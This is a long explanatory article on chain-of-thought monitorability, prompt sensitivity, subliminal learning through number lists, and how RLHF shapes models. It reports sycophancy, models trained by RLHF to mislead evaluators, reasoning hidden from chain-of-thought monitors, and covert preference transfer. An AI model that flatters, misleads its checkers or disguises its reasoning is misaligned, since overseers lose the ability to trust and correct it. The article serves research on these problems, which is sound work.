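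Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, doubts that a limit in the hundreds offers much protection. Circuit-complexity experts told him that a limit on depth is useful only when it is very low. In the cups puzzle, for example, if each round of combining swaps took five layers, a model with 100 layers would be deep enough for 20 rounds, which could combine about a million swaps, although it would also need enormous parallel capacity. By contrast, an earlier proposal by Fabien Roger would have counted a model as relying mainly on text even if it performed nearly 100,000 operations in a row between readable tokens. He estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 in a pass, so it could have looped 250 times before reaching that limit.

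Mint's opinion piece *Caution* accuses OpenAI of starting a race towards models that disclose less of their reasoning, and quotes the company's admission that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that three OpenAI safety researchers had raised concerns about monitoring before the company fired them, for reasons they dispute. If a model tended to disguise its reasoning, being able to work out more without writing would make that easier.

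None of this shows that looping caused the decline. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, though the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. The most direct evidence would be Astra's no-CoT horizon. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, says the work Astra does between its written reports is equivalent to about 30 minutes of human calculation "by some measures", but doesn't name the measures. On Greenblatt's trend, a model released nine months after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about seven minutes. Thirty minutes would be a large jump, and an unsourced number in a newspaper column is not enough evidence for it.

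### Better prediction, less writing

Pachocki had also said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), identified one such reason, which is that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. The paper found that some architectural changes improve it too. The models studied ranged from GPT-5 to Astra, according to a news summary by Inc. Russia.

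Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually give its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens in a text that the model did not see in training. A lower value means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean.)

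As a model gets better at predicting text, it could plausibly need to write out fewer steps, because human authors skip steps too. A textbook may set out an equation and continue "hence x = 7", leaving the algebra to the reader. To predict the 7, a base model has to do the missing algebra in its activations or recognise the equation. Training rewards it for either, before anyone asks it to write a chain of thought.

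draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better base-model perplexity can do more without writing, and calls on all the leading companies to publish both figures. The correlation doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more text, possibly including more of the test problems. Training models with the same depth but different perplexities, and then the reverse, on data that excluded the test problems would help to separate the causes.

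If perplexity matters as much as these studies suggest, limiting loops won't be enough to keep reasoning in the text. Developers would also have to stop improving their base models, and OpenAI treats lower perplexity as its main sign of progress on them. Pachocki and colleagues call no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

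How much of a model's reasoning appears in its text depends on the task as well as the model. A model that can handle ten-minute tasks without writing would still have to write out reasoning to complete a week-long project, but some of the ten-minute decisions along the way might never appear in the text.

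## Whether a prompt means to a model what it means to a person

Someone who writes a prompt usually thinks about how they would answer it and assumes the model will reason the same way. But a right answer shows only that something in the prompt was enough to produce it, which may not be what a person would have used. In the train question, a person works from 9:40 and 85 minutes, while a model might work from the colleague's note.

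### The prompt as evidence about a text

A base model learns to continue documents. Given a single question, it may write an answer, but it may also write more questions, because questions often come in lists. On this view, a prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next, and an instruction in the prompt is part of that evidence.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can predict text better by inferring what sort of author probably wrote it. In symbols,

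P(next words | prompt) = Σ P(next words | author, prompt) × P(author | prompt),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of author. A model doesn't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but good predictions will roughly agree with it.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and some believed both, even where the two contradicted each other. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. If an article opens with a claim from the first set, its author can't believe only the second, and is twice as likely to believe only the first as to believe both. After five such claims, the odds are 32 to 1.

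He trained a small network with an older design than the transformer on 10,000 of these articles, without identifying their authors. A probe could then determine the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting activations to the average for one kind of author, the network produced that kind of author's claims 89% of the time.

Larger models show something similar. Andreas had a version of GPT-3 continue a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate when Pat was a physicist, but expected the ball to land first when Pat had never seen the demonstration. A person would probably continue the story the same way, so this example doesn't help decide between the two accounts of what a prompt does.

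Clear requests don't distinguish the accounts either, because a clear request is usually followed by a helpful answer, so the accounts predict the same result. They differ over features that a person would ignore, such as careless spelling. It doesn't change a question's meaning, but it is evidence about the kind of page the question comes from, and so about how good the answer is likely to be. One weakness of the evidence account is that almost any feature could be evidence of something, which makes a surprising result easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

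### Absurd instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use instructions as people do. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Sensible instructions asked that question, while some misleading ones asked a different one, such as whether the first sentence was sports news. Irrelevant instructions put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about how long to boil fish flakes for stock.

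Most of the models then trained on 4 to 256 solved examples that used the same wording. They learned as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with the sensible instructions. GPT-3 was given 16 examples in its prompt, with no extra training, and did about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading wording.

The wording did make some difference. A three-billion-parameter version of T0, an early model trained to follow instructions, did significantly worse with questions like the one about sports when it had 8 to 128 examples. Models also did far worse when the prompt contained only the two sentences.

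The solved examples make these results less surprising. A person who saw 16 pairs of sentences, each marked "yes" or "no", might also work out the task and ignore an instruction about fish. Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than guessing. Of these, only T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, differed significantly in accuracy between all the kinds of instruction, and it still got many answers right when the instructions were absurd.

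A high score can also be a sign that a model has not followed its prompt. This happens, for example, when the prompt asks whether a sentence is sports news and the model instead correctly reports whether another sentence follows from it.

### Examples with the wrong answers

Many prompts contain a few solved examples, and a person would assume that the model learns from the answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced those answers with random ones, so a review that praised a film might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, each in two ways, on 26 sets of questions with 16 examples in each prompt.

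Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 percentage points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Two other changes caused larger drops. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source typically lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

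Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a rule from examples, because they follow no rule. With two possible labels, about half of random labels are right by chance. Reversed labels do follow a rule, such as calling every good film "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that in many model families, reversing more of the labels lowered the scores of large models but not of small ones, though on one task the scores of all the models fell.

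Later work mostly agrees. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models that could do a task usually did significantly worse at it when the labels were reversed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that reversed labels affected larger models more.

The lower score is a little misleading because the researchers marked the answers by the usual meaning of the labels. A person who saw sixteen good reviews labelled "negative" and bad ones labelled "positive" might well conclude that the labels were swapped and label new reviews the same way. In this respect, the larger models responded to the examples more as a person would.

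### Layout and wording

People barely notice whether a form says "Answer:" or "ANSWER -", but a model receives different tokens for each. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained solved examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so comparing models using a single format is risky.

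Rewording has large effects too. According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), one study of 20 models on 39 tasks found that paraphrasing an instruction changed which models scored higher. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat got only 9% of the answers right with its worst prompt and scored 45 points higher with its best.

Some of this may come from how answers are marked. If a program accepts only "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the model loses the point although it understood the question. Another common method compares the probabilities a model gives to the exact words of each option, so an unusual phrase can make a correct option score badly. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) dealt with this by scoring each option on its best paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in four open models with 70 to 120 billion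 parameters, so some of the apparent difference in knowledge came from how the options were phrased.

Recent models can also give quite stable answers when a question is reworded. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers asked models what they would deal with first in situations such as rain starting to fall on an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers reworded the questions and dropped any version that either of two judges rejected, which left 262. They asked four models each question four times and found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put subjects such as the dog first. The researchers note that other rewordings might still have an effect. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

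People's understanding also depends on how a text is presented. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison in which people had easily beaten models at understanding short statements. People again did well when they could look back at the statement while answering. When the statement disappeared before each question was shown, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat, while OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes. A model can attend to the whole prompt while it answers, so the fairest comparison is probably with people who can reread.

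### Irrelevant and unreadable prompts

A prompt can work even if no person can read it. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for garbled strings that have the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. The search compares the texts that a model is likely to write after each one. If p* is the original prompt and p the garbled one, the difference is

D_KL[ P(text | p*) ‖ P(text | p) ],

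which is zero when the model is equally likely to write any given text after either.

For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 a hundred documents that a model had written from the original prompt and asked it to guess the prompt. GPT-4's guesses were readable, but the garbled strings had an effect closer to the original's. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) also reports that the strings worked on several other models, including commercial ones, so their effect wasn't specific to one set of weights.

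It is less clear how the garbled strings work. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) recounts that in some model families they survive shuffling at least as well as ordinary prompts do, and in others they don't. Replacing some of their tokens at random harms them more than it harms ordinary prompts, perhaps because ordinary language repeats itself and the garbled strings don't. The experiment shows that a prompt can have a given effect without making sense to a person, but not that a model processes a sensible prompt in the same way as its garbled twin.

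In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues tried something similar on newer models, with prompts that people can read but that have nothing to do with the task. They had one model write 24 such prompts, full of invented characters and rituals, and rejected any that mentioned the subject or gave advice on solving problems. They kept the five that led to the most correct answers, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They used new questions for the final test.

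With these irrelevant prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven sets of questions, compared with 59.8% when the prompt asked it to write out its steps. In two models with about a billion parameters, they did about as well as the best standard prompts. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B, they did better, averaging 57.8% against 49.4%. The team also tried strings of mostly meaningless characters, with just enough English to say how to present the answer. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did on graduate-level science questions.

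| Prompt | Correct answers | Chose option A when that was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt or direct command | 41% | 92% |
| Irrelevant but readable | 54% | nearly 100% |
| Mostly gibberish | 55% | 57% |

Gibberish prompts raised accuracy but did not make the model choose A every time. The most effective prompts for making it choose A were readable ones about coming first, so their meaning evidently mattered.

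The comparison with standard prompts favours the irrelevant ones, because the search picked them using questions with known answers. A tool that tunes sensible prompts in a similar way averaged 68.0%, which leaves a gap of about 5 points. The standard prompts also did surprisingly badly. A 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 solved only a third of one set of maths problems when asked to write out its steps. The irrelevant prompts may have helped partly by getting the model to finish with an answer the marking program could read.

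One of the transfer results fits that explanation. Batorski and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B school maths problems with irrelevant prompts they found for medical questions. Its accuracy was 14%, compared with 90% with prompts found for maths. The medical questions were multiple choice and the maths problems weren't, so the prompts may have encouraged the wrong form of answer. A person comparing the two sets of prompts would have no reason to expect either to help with maths.

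In all of these tests, the model still received the real question after the irrelevant text. The results show that irrelevant text can change how well a model answers a question, but not that models ignore what questions mean.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

Training data can mislead a reader even more than a prompt can. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote, an effect they called subliminal learning. This effect comes from training, which changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt changes only the input.

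In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, so the remaining lists never mention cats. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before training.

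Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument about models that start from the same weights. In a simplified form, suppose the student has the starting weights θ, and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

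Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can move the student towards the weights that made the teacher favour cats. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the overlap could be negative.

The argument doesn't quite cover a teacher that only has an instruction in its prompt, because its weights are the same as the student's and Δ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for that case. They averaged the difference that the instruction makes to the teacher's activations:

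v = average over prompts x of [h(instruction + x) − h(neutral instruction + x)],

where h stands for the activations. Adding v to a model's activations had much the same effect as giving it the instruction. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Animals for which adding v had no effect, such as raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer either.

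Other teams have reproduced the effect, but they disagree about when it happens. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They usually used LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

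Tang and colleagues also tested whether the two models must share a starting point. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The table gives results for versions of Pythia, a family of small open models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
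| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting point, then, but in these models it is far weaker without one. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing the teacher's model no longer gave them a consistent advantage. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which makes the transfer easier to explain.

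A person could also sometimes find part of the signal by counting the numbers, though not by reading the lists. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher put each number first in a list, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A person who found this pattern still wouldn't know that it stood for an animal.

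Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student from a different family, Nemotron, did not improve. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can also make similar answers more likely, so a teacher that prefers emerald may shift a student towards related colours. This fits the point in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student has come to like owls or just tends to mention them.

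Whether a model shows a preference it picked up in training can depend on a detail of the prompt that, to a person, doesn't change the question. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening line that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. When they asked about its favourite animal after the same opening line, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies. After Qwen's usual opening line, it did so in 0.9%.

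### Testing a reading of a prompt

A recent chat model will probably do roughly what it is asked when the request is ordinary. It is much less certain that the model used the same parts of the prompt a person would, or that the parts a person would skip had no effect. A prompt's success on one model is also weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

To check this, a researcher can change one feature of the prompt while keeping its meaning. In the train question, they could write 09:40 instead of 9:40, move the colleague's note above the question, or say that the journey "lasts" 85 minutes instead of "takes" 85 minutes. The answer should still be 11:05. Højer's first measure describes the same consistency, but for changes of names instead of rewording. The researcher should run each version many times and accept a correct answer in any form.

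A model could pass this test by answering 11:05 whatever the prompt said, so it needs a second test that changes the meaning and keeps everything else the same. The answer should become 11:15 if the journey takes 95 minutes, but stay at 11:05 if only the colleague's guess changes to 11:15. Webson and Pavlick's absurd instructions and the reversed labels are tests of this second kind, and they revealed things that rewording alone would not have shown.

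For training data, the equivalent is to train two copies of a model, one on the data in question and one on similar data from a source without the suspected trait, and compare how they behave. The comparison has to include the prompts the model will receive in use, because a test with Qwen's usual opening line would have shown no sign of the wolves.

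## How RLHF changes what a model does by default

The Qwen model picked up its preference for wolves from lists of numbers, but developers also change a model's preferences deliberately, so that it responds in a certain way unless the prompt asks for something else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3, a base model, continued with another question, about what you can learn from socks, and then a mock dialogue about the taste of enlightenment. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using RLHF, answered the question. It wrote that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of meditation.

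InstructGPT's answer is nonsense, but it is at least an answer, which is what a person who asks a question expects.

### Training on human comparisons

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. In the first, it hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these responses. This step alone produces a model that usually answers questions.

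Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other. The loss treats σ, the logistic function, of the first score minus the second as the probability that a person prefers the first response. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 3 means about 95% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the scores reflect a tendency among them rather than a shared standard.

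In the last step, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored them. Training then made high-scoring responses more likely. If π₀ gives the probabilities of the model before this step and π those of the model in training, the training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The second term penalizes the language model for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what people ranked, so without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

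### What the training aims at

The best possible result of this last step has a simple form. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty must be the same for every response, since otherwise the model could raise its average by moving probability from one response to another. Solving for π gives the formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023):

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

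Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose that after the first step, a model answers the train question with just "11:05" in 80% of its attempts and shows the arithmetic in the other 20%. If 95% of people prefer the version with arithmetic, its reward is about 3 higher than the bare answer's. With β = 1, its weight becomes 0.2 × e³, or about 4.02, compared with 0.8 for the bare answer. Its probability therefore rises from 20% to 4.02 / 4.82, or about 83%.

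A weaker penalty makes the change more extreme. The table adds a second response, which the model initially writes half the time and which 55% of people prefer to the alternative.

| β | Starts at 20%, and 95% of people prefer it | Starts at 50%, and 55% of people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 83% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 98% |

In the bottom row, a slight majority among the raters becomes a near-certainty in the model.

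Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, where the starting model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward is the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimal model would always write the highest-scoring response, even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly.

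Real training doesn't have to reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, using the explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

### Instructions, variety and confidence

The most obvious change is that models follow instructions. Raters preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, although OpenAI had hired them through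 the same companies as those who had.

The responses also become less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone, using models based on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. They collected 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning and in what they implied. RLHF substantially reduced the variety among responses to the same prompt and, to a lesser extent, across different prompts. For RLHF training on summaries, they set β to 0.05, as in the bottom row of the table. But the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar material, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts.

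The loss of variety from RLHF does no harm when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem for someone who wants ten different story ideas. Less variety also makes repetition less informative, because a model that gives the same explanation ten times out of ten may simply be giving the one that earned the highest reward.

Fine-tuning without RLHF can also make a model more certain and less varied. In 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about how much more certain and less varied OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was than its base model. Janus blamed RLHF in the original title, but changed it and added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the effect was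 stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which were less certain than base models.

This seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, who found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's predictions for the next token from variety in whole responses, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. Despite the correction, janus's findings may still show an effect of selecting for human approval, since fine-tuning a model on the samples that people rated highest is another way of doing that. The loss of variety may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more varied responses of similar quality after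 adding a reward that encourages a model to vary its choice of tokens.

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a probability of 70%, for example, are right 70% of the time. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), base models are often well calibrated but may lose that calibration after RLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described such a loss after post-training.

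The formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model gives its most probable option a probability of 60%, and that option is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that option 2 points higher than the alternatives, then at β = 1 its probability rises to 92%. The option is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is now badly overconfident.

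### Whether post-training changes only style

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) argues that post-training mostly changes a model's style, and that a few good examples in the prompt can get similar behaviour from a base model. The InstructGPT results give this some support. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues put examples of instruction-following in GPT-3's prompt. The examples evidently brought out some of the same behaviour, but a large gap remained.

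The formula is also partly consistent with the claim, because it only changes the probabilities of responses the starting model could already write. But those responses differ in content as well as style, so changing their probabilities can also make a right answer more likely than a wrong one.

More recent work shows that post-training can change more than style. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour each side of six such trade-offs. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training.

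With further training, the models also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could still tell which option matched the view in the prompt. In most failures they couldn't, and in only a small share they recognised the right option but chose the other one. RLHF and direct training on comparisons also made models harder to steer. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer than their ability to pick it from two options, but it declined too.

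When a model loses the ability to recognise a point of view, more than its style has changed. The researchers restored much of this ability by training the models only to match options with views, which left their default choices mostly intact. This extra training could have retaught the knowledge, so the result doesn't settle whether the models had lost it or had only stopped using it. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas companies combine many aims. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can have this effect, but it doesn't show how much it has affected the models people use.

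### The assistant as a default character

In Andreas's account, a model predicts text partly by inferring what sort of author wrote it. Post-training can be seen as making one author, a helpful assistant, very likely for almost any prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as editor, oracle and ghost, and again while playing no role. They then calculated

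v = average activations with no role − average activations across the roles.

This direction is called the Assistant Axis. It is similar to the main direction along which the roles differ. The consultant and reviewer roles are close to the assistant's end, while the bard and ghost roles are at the other.

Changing a model's position on the axis changes how it describes itself. When the researchers told Qwen3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they also pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The first answer is true and the second is false, but in both cases the model wrote what fitted the character. Readers should therefore be as cautious about what a model writes about itself in the assistant role as they would be if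 it were playing another character.

The assistant seems to draw on characters that base models already learned from human writing. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two post-trained models and used it to push the activations of the corresponding base models while they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. This fits the idea that post-training mainly selects from what a base model can already do, though post-training also adds new associations, such as being an AI.

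The prompt can still move a model away from this default. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant's end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. In Qwen, harmful responses were more common after a first reply that was further from the assistant's end. The role also mattered, as Qwen gave more harmful responses when playing a demon than when playing an angel at a similar distance.

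The researchers also stopped the activations from falling below a set level on the axis. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change a model's character, with no overall loss of performance on four standard tests. That is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, and that ordinary post-training only loosely ties the model to its assistant character.

### Explanations that win approval

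In the train example, training made the model about four times as likely to write out the arithmetic, because people preferred to see it. Training would have had the same effect if the model had copied 11:05 from the colleague's note, because neither the raters nor the reward model has information about where the answer came from. If replies like "your colleague's note gives 11:05" got lower ratings, training would make them rarer, even when they were the accurate explanation.

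RLHF therefore selects for explanations that convince raters. It also selects for accuracy if accurate explanations are more convincing, which is often true when raters can check them. A rater who notices that 85 minutes is not 1 hour 35 minutes will mark that explanation down. But this removes only the errors that raters notice, and it would take a hint test to find out whether a model that wrote correct arithmetic had used the note without saying so.

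People's ratings also favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants consistently flattered users across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering response over a correct one. Using such a model to select responses sometimes made the chosen responses less truthful.

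Flattery has more than one cause, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it at 13 points in the training of five series of models. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. These included versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet through training on preferences, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation. When the user suggested a particular alternative, most post-trained models gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones. People usually give way more readily when unsure, but a reader who takes a model's change of answer as a sign of doubt will often be wrong.

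The word "sycophancy" can mislead in a similar way. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that it implies insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a motive. A model can agree with users too often just because agreement earned higher scores in training. Batzner and colleagues also criticise researchers for not testing how people perceive the responses their studies count as sycophantic.

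OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

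OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to expose the problem, since users will tend to approve of a model that has learned to please them. This is OpenAI's own early account, and it covers several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

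A wrong answer with a convincing explanation is harder to catch than flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied question-answering and programming tasks that people found hard to check. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at persuading evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. No one had trained them to mislead, but the reward came from fallible judgements, so a model got as much reward for persuading a judge as for being right.

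### Easier to predict, harder to trace

RLHF makes a model much more likely to respond to a prompt as an ordinary reader would expect. Someone who asks GPT-3 a question has to consider what kind of web page it might have come from. InstructGPT will usually answer the question, because the people who decided which responses to reward read prompts in the ordinary way.

The same training makes a response weaker evidence of how the model produced it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. In human writing, such caution usually indicates doubt. The researchers suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model was uncertain or had learned that cautious answers score well.

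Base models are not very transparent either, but they imitate writing by people whose words often reflected their reasons or doubts. RLHF directly trains a model to use wording that raters like, and different processes inside the model can then produce similar text.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports something similar for flattery. It proposes three kinds and compares them in 948 situations where a model was under social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the models' activations separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. The perfect score needs some caution, because activations contain so many numbers that a classifier can easily find a dividing line between small groups. The situations may also have differed in other ways that affected the activations. Even so, the result suggests that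 similar flattering replies can come from different processes.

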